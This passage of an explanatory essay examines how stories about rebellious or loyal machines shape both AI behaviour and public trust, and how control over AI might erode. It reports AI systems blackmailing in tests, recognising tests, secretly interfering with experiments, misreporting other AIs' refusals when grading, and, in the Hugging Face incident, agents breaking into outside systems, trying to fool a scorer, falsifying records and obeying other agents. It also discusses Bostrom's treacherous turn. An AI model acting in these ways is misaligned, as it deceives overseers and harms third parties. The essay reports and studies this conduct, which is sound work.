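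This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with stories, but Anthropic used more capable models, and its stories explained why the AI acted as it did. A small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a question about designing its successor.

### Essays, human villains and who is responsible

Some of the text that could make AI misbehave was written by people trying to prevent misbehaviour. Turner told Transformer that much of the bad behaviour in tests closely matches what safety researchers had predicted in blog posts and papers. The researchers may have predicted correctly, they may be finding only what they look for, or their writing may have helped cause the behaviour. In one fairly direct example, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from transcripts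 of the company's published research on deception.

Human behaviour is another possible source. The blogger seawasp argues that people do these things and that models learn from what people write about themselves. This objection is especially strong for blackmail. HAL kills to avoid disconnection and Skynet starts a nuclear war, but neither threatens to expose an affair. That kind of threat comes from stories and news about people. Models could still have learned from fiction about AI that an AI resists being switched off, and learned the method from human examples.

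The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doubts that pretraining text matters much. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude usually behaves like the assistant its developer trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude on documents claiming that Claude constantly cheats to get high scores. This made Claude cheat more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group has an interest in its conclusion, since it writes stories about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues' results after post-training count against that conclusion, though their post-training didn't target the behaviour they tested, and a company's might.

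The group also argues that asking authors to stop writing about bad AI would achieve little even if the hypothesis is true, because one more story hardly changes a collection that already contains thousands. Developers choose the training text, and they can filter it, label stories about bad AI as bad, or add better examples.

For the same reason, blaming science fiction can sound like an excuse. IFLScience reported Anthropic's explanation and noted that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had used their books for training without permission. In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) asks whether people should stop talking about faulty models as if they were human. Saying that bad books corrupted a model does make a defective product sound like a person who was led astray. But the technical post doesn't excuse Anthropic, because it traces the failure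 to the company's own training.

### After the blackmail stopped

A model with a perfect score on a well-known test may still behave badly elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on imitations of the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%, so recognising the test doesn't fully explain the improvement.

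Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in simulated workplaces, prompted partly by a real case in which an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another AI and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In another, an older Claude model, Opus 4.5, helped a nervous employee reveal that her company had exaggerated a safety result.

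Newer Claude models misreported other AIs' behavior when grading them. Researchers showed the models records of an AI refusing an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was no. When the researchers said that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74% of the time. The rate fell to 3% when they said that the wrong answer would help train them out instead.

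These rates don't apply to AI in general, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and chose refusals that Claude models were likely to sympathise with. The case studies also don't show where the behaviour came from. Still, the models in these cases acted more like a story's hero than like Skynet, deceiving or defying the people in charge for reasons that many readers would find admirable. Stories about a principled AI could prevent blackmail but also encourage such deception and defiance, unless they also show the AI objecting openly and then accepting the decision.

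## Which picture misleads more, and would different stories help?

### The case against the rebel

Some people who warn about AI dislike *The Terminator* as much as people who think the warnings are exaggerated do. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. She objected to the character's malice, which she said real systems don't have. Someone who thinks a dangerous AI must hate people will look for hatred and relax if there isn't any. The Terminator's body is also misleading, because an AI doesn't need one to do harm over a computer network.

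The political scientist Hermann (2018), in *Terminator won't save us*, shared the Royal Society's worry that science fiction distracts people from the problems AI already poses. She doesn't think the stories are worthless, though. In Elephant in the Lab's *AI, science fiction and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, she reads Skynet as a metaphor for inhumane institutions and ideologies, so on her reading viewers are mistaken to take it as a forecast about computers.

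Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) give the fullest version of the distraction argument in *Strong and weak AI narratives*. They call narratives "strong" if they give machines humanlike or superhuman abilities, and "weak" if they describe the limited systems that people already use. They fear that talk of losing control to machines draws attention away from bias, fake news and copyright.

Bory and colleagues' own evidence about policy is less worrying. Politicians use grand language, and one draft report for the European Parliament suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. But the researchers found that regulations mostly deal with specific uses, and that the EU's AI Act makes no clear reference to strong AI when it lists risks. At least in that case, lawmakers dealt with ordinary harms despite the grand language.

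Hearing about AI catastrophe doesn't seem to stop the public from worrying about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. However, a headline is much weaker than a film, and politicians can attend to fewer issues than the public can worry about, so some distraction from immediate harms is still possible.

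### The case against the loyal tool

The loyal machine gets less criticism than the rebellious one, perhaps because it doesn't frighten anyone. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, points out that an AI in a story has to be able to talk to the other characters. This reinforces people's habit of taking communication as a sign of intelligence. The novelist L. R. Lam adds that people may then trust a chatbot's answers without checking them.

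In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a court filing, and the chatbot invented several of the cases he cited. When he asked whether they were real, it told him they were. He later said he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of super search engine. In *Star Trek*, the crew can usually trust their computer's answers to such questions.

This doesn't show that Schwartz got the idea from television. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. People were therefore already mistaking fluent replies for understanding before *Star Trek* first aired later that year. Singler herself says science fiction isn't to blame.

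The same mistake can make someone think a chatbot has feelings. Bory and colleagues describe Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He compared it to a child of seven or eight who happens to know physics, and he asked his colleagues to take good care of it. Google rejected his claim and fired him. The claim still advertised LaMDA, because a product that could convince one of Google's own engineers sounded impressive.

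Stories about loyal machines also make it easy to overlook whose interests a machine serves. The crew of the *Enterprise* seldom have to ask who else their computer works for, but the owner of a voice assistant should, because the company that runs it may want to sell them something.

### Asimov's rules and Bryson's servants

Asimov built many of his plots on failures of his Three Laws, though people sometimes cite the laws as a solution. In "Runaround", a robot named Speedy gets a casual order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. Because Speedy is expensive, its makers have strengthened the law requiring it to protect itself. Speedy ends up circling the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance, while the two men who need the selenium are running out of time.

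In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective works out that robots can commit murder if nobody tells them the whole plan. One robot poisons a drink and another serves it, and neither knows it is harming anyone.

A designer who wanted to use Asimov's laws would have to fill several gaps. The First Law doesn't define harm, and its ban on harm through inaction could oblige a robot to stop its owner from smoking. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings without specifying which ones, so it doesn't settle whom to obey when two people disagree, or whether to obey a burglar. In the later novels, two robots add a law that puts humanity above any individual, and one of them uses it to justify letting the Earth slowly become radioactive for humanity's long-term good. Even if the gaps were filled, post-training can't guarantee that a model will follow a rule in every situation.

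The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends the loyal tool as a goal. In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), she argued that robots should be servants that people own, and that nobody should treat them as persons. If we hold a robot responsible for what it does, its maker or owner can escape blame. People may also spend time and affection on it that they could have given each other. She later acknowledged that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history. She also helped draft British principles for robotics that place duties on people rather than robots, much as the European Parliament later did with Asimov's laws. One principle is that designers shouldn't use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.

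Bryson's argument is about what people ought to build, so an AI that behaves badly doesn't refute it. But a perfectly obedient tool would carry out bad orders, so its builders would still have to decide whose orders it should follow and when it should refuse.

### Can a story be evidence?

In an October 2007 essay on "generalization from fictional evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that they used these stories as a starting point, much as they might use a historical case, even though they didn't believe them to be true. A storyteller has to commit to one outcome and chooses it for drama. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct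 without warning. Such a film would be dull, but that doesn't make the event less likely.

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for the drama in these stories isn't enough. Someone who starts from the Terminator and adjusts may end up imagining a slightly less hostile Terminator and never consider a system that is nothing like it. Someone who starts from the *Star Trek* computer may make the same mistake.

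The usual reply is that a story can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) makes the related argument that science fiction can serve as a warning and help people understand new developments in AI, although apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications.

This works better for some stories than for others. *The Naked Sun* disproves the claim that a robot that would never knowingly harm a person couldn't be used for murder. One consistent counterexample is enough, even one Asimov made up. *The Terminator* doesn't disprove anything in this way. It depicts a military computer becoming self-aware and deciding to exterminate people without showing that this could happen, just as it depicts time travel without showing that it's possible. To find out whether a computer could turn against people,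 we need an argument or an observation from outside the film.

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction and argues that reading fiction literally does damage. But an idea can come from fiction, or resemble a film, and still be true.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Some evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model with one task, to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and nobody had told them to attack anyone else.

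Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents working on these tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in these messages during the incident were among the 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

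The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the code, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting it.

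In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". The August reports contradict the claim that it didn’t know. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the other agents. One stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and one of them called what the others were doing "clearly unethical".

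| What the agents did | Fits a loyal tool? | Fits a rebel? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept trying to pass the test they had been given | Yes | No |
| Attacked another company, though many knew it was out of bounds | No | Yes |
| Tried to falsify records of their actions | No | Partly, since the target was usually the scorer |
| Took orders from other agents | Partly, since they obeyed the wrong party | No |
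| Risked failing their own tasks to help the others | No | No |
| Refused to join the attack | No | No |

So the agents had a tool's goal but sometimes used a rebel's methods. They looked most rebellious when some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since access helps with almost any goal. But the agents showed little interest in their own survival, and some agreed to end their runs early so the others could learn something about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

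Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, compares the incident to *2001* and argues that HAL is a better warning than Skynet because HAL kills to resolve conflicting orders, not out of hatred. Rojas is right that hatred played no part in the incident, but the rest of the comparison is looser because the agents had an impossible task rather than conflicting orders. Rojas also presents the real danger as an AI that doesn't understand us. But many of these agents knew they weren't supposed to attack Hugging Face and did it anyway, which is harder to fix than a misunderstanding.

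The incident doesn't show how the same models would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had tested them with reduced safeguards, and it later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which were sometimes unreliable, to read most of the records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal its real reasons.

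OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during an earlier training run and that the training had rewarded it, so there is no need to blame robot stories.

The attack still weakens the argument that stories of rebellion distract people from present harms, because AI agents acting against their developers' intentions have now harmed a real company. Bory and colleagues could reasonably treat loss of control as hypothetical in 2024. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and OpenAI used the same phrase.

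Nobody has measured which picture misleads people more. The picture of the loyal tool probably causes more everyday mistakes, because people decide whether to believe a chatbot far more often than they make decisions about a machine uprising. It would also have been the worse guide for OpenAI's engineers in July, since it gives no reason to watch a system that is working hard on its assigned task. Stories of rebellious machines correctly show that a system can escape its makers' control, but they are mostly wrong about why. That error matters when people feel reassured because a system has no malice.

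### Writing better stories on purpose

Several organisations have tried to supply other pictures. The novelist Neal Stephenson started Project Hieroglyph after the president of Arizona State University told him that science-fiction writers had been the ones slacking off. By "hieroglyph" Stephenson means an image simple enough for many engineers to share as a goal, and he gave Asimov's robot as one example. The project asked contributors to its 2014 anthology to avoid hackers, hyperspace and holocausts. Stephenson consulted a structural engineer for his own story, which is about a steel tower 20 kilometres high. Nobody has built the tower, and there seems to be no study of whether the anthology changed what its readers thought or made.

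The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest was more directly about AI. Entrants had to describe a 2045 that was not a dystopia and in which AI as capable as people had existed for at least five years. Scientific American describes entries in which a central AI distributes goods fairly, or AI programs argue for peace. The institute also helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, until a once-in-a-generation murder shakes the residents.

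Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, in which people agree on a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead to it, as a possible remedy for the imagination gap. A group might decide, for example, that by 2045 every hospital should be able to check its AI's diagnoses, then ask what hospitals would need by 2040 and what someone would have to pay for by 2030. Unlike a story about a happy town, this produces a plan that other people can criticise. Vicsek and Pinter didn't test the idea, and they warn that its effect depends on whether the results reach the wider public and policymakers.

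There is little evidence that any of this changes attitudes to AI. Scientific American gives no results for the contests beyond the entries. In what is probably the closest experiment, by Appel and colleagues, *Robot and Frank* gave people a clearer idea of service robots but didn't clearly make them more willing to use one. Research on climate fiction isn't very encouraging either. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020) found that reading a short story about climate change had small effects on people's beliefs and attitudes, and these were no longer statistically significant a month later.

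A proper test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a winning entry, take part in backcasting or do something unrelated, then ask everyone a month later to describe a good future with AI. They would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They should measure trust separately, because a project could help people imagine a good future and also make them trust a bad product.

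The main objection to commissioned optimism is that it can serve as advertising. In 2025 Google, which sells AI, began funding short films about people's relationship with AI through its AI on Screen programme. The films may be good, but Google has an obvious interest in friendlier machines on screen. The Future of Life Institute is harder to accuse of advertising, since it organised a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. But its contest required a happy outcome, so we can't use the entries to judge whether one is likely. Yudkowsky's warning against treating fiction as evidence applies to hopeful stories as much as to frightening ones.

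Hopeful stories aren't the only alternative. *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) proposes thinking about AI through Franz Kafka's *The Trial* instead of *Frankenstein*, to stop treating control as a struggle for dominance. In *The Trial*, a man never finds out what he is accused of. The Hugging Face incident had a Kafkaesque side. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the board existed.

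## Does trust in today's systems decide how much control is possible later?

People who worry about loyal and rebellious machines often assume that trust in today's AI will decide how much control people have over later systems. They use two versions of this claim to warn of opposite mistakes.

In one version of the argument, trust is the danger because people hand work over to AI systems they trust. They get out of practice, employers stop training anyone to do the work by hand, and eventually taking it back would cost more than anyone is willing to pay. The other version concerns distrust. Frightened people vote for strict rules, refuse to use AI or press governments to stop funding it, and the technology stays restricted, including parts that would have helped them.

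People can lose options for controlling an AI system, such as inspecting, restricting, pausing, replacing or switching it off, without any machine rebelling. If a hospital has dismissed the doctors who read its scans, it still has the right to switch off the program that replaced them, but doing so would leave nobody to read the scans.

Good evidence, mostly from older technologies, supports some steps in both stories. The evidence that trust drives them is much weaker.

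### Reliance and lost skills

Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines long before chatbots. Lee and See's review of this research, *Trust in automation* (2004), treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and concludes that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, while an overworked operator may use a system without much confidence in it.

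Their examples include both kinds of mistake. After the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Trust can also be too coarse. Someone may trust a program that is right 99% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Or they may fail to distinguish between a system's functions, and trust a chatbot to cite court cases because it corrects grammar well.

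*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens after people hand work over to machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. She argued that operators can do this job well only if they are still doing the work themselves.

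Taking over from an automated system requires practice. A skilled operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and make the process swing back and forth. The operator also has to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

Watching a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. People are especially bad at monitoring a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

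The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they knew what to do in an emergency. Their successors never had that experience. A company may therefore conclude early on that its staff can always step in, and be wrong ten years later even though the machine hasn't changed. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most operator training. Training is also hardest to justify to whoever pays for it when operators rarely have to intervene.

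Bainbridge reasoned from cases and other people's experiments, and didn't follow a group of operators as their skills declined. Later studies partly support her. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble keeping track of the plane's position or diagnosing a fault without the usual automation. A review called *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

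Some evidence also comes from AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced a program for spotting precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the program, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22% in the three months after. The clinics didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. But if the program caused the drop, it affected doctors' skill within months.

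This loss of skill is not inevitable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A clinic could likewise do every fifth examination without the program. It would have to accept slightly worse results now so that its doctors can cope if the program fails.

### What a good record can show

People usually come to trust a system because it has worked. That is reasonable, but they tend to conclude more from a good record than it supports.

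Suppose a program has decided 300 benefit claims, and an auditor finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the program fails in no more than about 1% of cases.

If a program passes 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. For a program that handles a million claims a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 wrong decisions. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the 300 trials can't rule out 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the program makes no more than one mistake per million decisions, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

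The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the auditor checked 300 nearly identical claims, they provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones. And if one claim in 10,000 involves an unusual situation that the program gets wrong half the time, there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 trials included it. At a million claims a year, that situation would still cause about 50 mistakes.

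A new version of the program also changes the conditions. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines how people might ignore this. Driverless vehicles and military robots cause some accidents, engineers make them smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that "The smarter the AI, the safer it is". By the time researchers are testing a far more capable system, decades of data seem to support releasing it, whole industries depend on the technology, and the people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times.

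Bostrom argues that the pattern could then reverse, in what he calls a treacherous turn. An AI that wants something its makers don't want has reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they could stop it, but it may lose that reason once it is strong. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes a passage on why passing a test doesn't show whether an AI is friendly, since friendly and unfriendly AIs would both behave well in it.

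An AI can also make this turn without planning it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, and it becomes more useful as it becomes more capable. Then it discovers that it could make the sponsor happy by putting electrodes in their brain. Its goal hasn't changed, but it built its good record when it had fewer ways to achieve that goal.

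Even very simple programs can behave differently in a test without scheming. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, once tested each mutant separately to remove those that copied themselves too fast. The population evolved programs that detected the test and didn't copy themselves during it.

Still, nobody has seen a treacherous turn on the scale Bostrom describes. He imagined an AI behaving better and better until the disaster. But in 2025 and 2026 developers found models misbehaving in tests and, in the Hugging Face attack, outside them, while people could still stop the models. This is encouraging because it gives developers a warning, though only about the kinds of misbehaviour they notice.

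### Why it gets harder to go back

The best-known argument that control becomes harder with time comes from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The argument doesn't mention trust.

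Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of them would cause. By the time people could see the pollution, they had already built suburbs, motorways and jobs around the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that waiting is hard to avoid because many effects become visible only after a technology is in wide use.

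People can come to depend on a technology without trusting it. A commuter who hates cars but lives 20 miles from work still needs one.

Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging with Collingridge's other arguments, which include several remedies. He advised keeping alternatives available to avoid depending on any one technology, preferring decisions that can be corrected later, and limiting how entrenched a technology becomes. Many small units are easier to change than a few large ones. A company that followed this advice with AI might keep two suppliers and a written procedure for working without either.

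OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was a small test of how hard it is to withdraw an AI system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It retired the model for good in February 2026, so users' dependence delayed the withdrawal by half a year but didn't prevent it. OpenAI also had a newer model to offer them, but a replacement wouldn't help if the aim were to do without AI.

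In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger loss of control that could happen without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work, this need disappears, and votes or boycotts may not make up for the influence people lose.

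Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with oil states. A government funded by oil rather than taxes depends less on its citizens and tends to pay them less attention, and a government funded by the profits of AI companies might do the same. Even if it shared the money generously, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues use this to explain why one institution may fail to correct another, since using the state to protect people from the economy makes them more vulnerable to the state.

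In this account, people hand over work to AI mainly because of competition. A firm that insists on human oversight is slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that does so risks falling behind its enemies. Skills may disappear before the machines are ready, because few people will train for a job they expect AI to take. A manager could distrust AI completely and still adopt it to stay in business.

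Kulveit and colleagues predict that the eventual loss of influence would be "effectively irreversible". They support individual steps with history and economics, but nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is important because such a slow process would give people many chances to interrupt it, even if each interruption required sacrifices.

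### Where distrust did restrict a technology

Nuclear power shows that public distrust can stop a technology even after the money has been spent. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open the country's first nuclear power station, which was already built. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US rules required an evacuation plan for each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could get people off the island safely and refused to take part in one. The plant's owner agreed to close it in 1989.

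Distrust was only one influence on the industry, and it had most effect where the people who felt it could vote on reactors or veto them. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. France built most of its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s despite large protests. The government controlled the electricity company and didn't hold a referendum.

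Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power is a useful case for the argument about dependence. In 2010, the country got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the government decided to close every reactor, and the last three shut down in April 2023. The withdrawal was costly and slow, as Collingridge would have predicted, but it was possible because Germany had other sources of electricity, including coal, which is worse for the climate and for people's lungs.

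Public distrust led Europe to restrict genetically modified crops early. Governments stopped approving new ones in 1998, soon after "mad cow disease" had damaged people's confidence in food regulators. Approvals resumed in 2004 under stricter rules, including labels on food. The restrictions mainly affected crops that shoppers and voters could see. Europe's farmers still grow very little genetically modified food, but its farm animals eat a great deal of imported genetically modified soya.

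Americans had similar worries about these crops, but the effects were very different from those in Europe. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, about half said that genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods. Yet more than 90% of American maize and soya is genetically modified. Regulators had approved the crops under existing laws, farmers liked them, and for two decades no national rule required food companies to label them.

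Both precedents support the view that distrust can lead to restriction if institutions provide a way to act on it. They are less useful for judging whether restriction improves control. If a country refuses a power station, it has no station to control, but if it refuses AI, it may still have to deal with systems that other countries build.

### Slow adoption and other sources of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people are losing control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect its economic effects to take decades. New methods may appear quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and customers have to reorganise their work. Electric generators had existed for nearly 40 years before factories became much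 more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around electric power.

They also argue that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor has spotted the problem. The case shows why caution makes sense, but it isn't a very reassuring example of caution, because the hospitals found out only after they had started using the program.

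According to one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This was good evidence that most people didn't yet depend on AI. The data is now more than two years old, so it doesn't show how much people depend on AI today.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. Bainbridge's work suggests that this will be harder than it sounds, since people are bad at supervising work they no longer do. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. The point is fair, because adoption can start slowly and speed up later.

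Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about how much control will be possible later, but neither side treats public trust as the main cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and slow-moving organisations to preserve control. They mention the stock market crash of May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because of automatic trading. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually weaken such rules.

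Whether a company can shut down a model later also depends on whether it has published the model, not on how much the public trusts it. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, but once it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back, however dangerous it later finds the model to be.

### Less trust and more use

In the United States, use of AI has risen as trust in it has fallen. If trust decided whether people handed work over to AI, use should have fallen too.

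In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, unlike many online polls, which anyone can join. In Pew's 2021 survey, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Pew had shortened "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence" in its question, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

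The table compares Pew's latest result with three other surveys: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| US poll, 2026 | What it asked about AI | Negative | Positive |
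|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or more good in daily life? | 53% | 34% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society? | 57% | 42% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Bad or good for you personally? | 49% | 50% |
| Navigator, October | Unfavourable or favourable view? | 45% | 46% |

So the way the question is asked does matter. Roser included the ABC/Post/Ipsos question about society, which drew clearly negative answers, but the same survey found people evenly divided on whether AI was good for them personally. Navigator's respondents were also evenly divided, after being negative by nine points a month earlier, but one month's change in one poll isn't much evidence of a recovery. Opinion is clearer on the speed of development. According to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing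 too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans hold that view.

Yet Navigator Research found that more people used AI every week than had a favourable view of it. Quinnipiac reported in March that use had increased while opinions had worsened. The pattern extends beyond the US. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average trust in AI fell while use rose.

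People may trust AI with a particular task and distrust it in general. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the ABC/Post/Ipsos survey, describes a 33-year-old woman in Missouri who found AI very useful in a legal dispute over housing. She had also mistaken AI-generated videos for real ones, and she didn't want her children to use AI in place of real human contact. Her view of AI depends on what it is used for, as Lee and See would recommend. A pollster who asks her for a single opinion of AI will miss that distinction.

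A nation's general trust in AI is a poor guide to how much work its people hand over to it. Some may use AI because their employer requires it or their competitors use it. Trust may still affect how much individuals use AI, since those who trust it more tend to use it more.

Many Americans worry about becoming dependent on AI but still use it. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos survey, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction.

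### From distrust to rules and pauses

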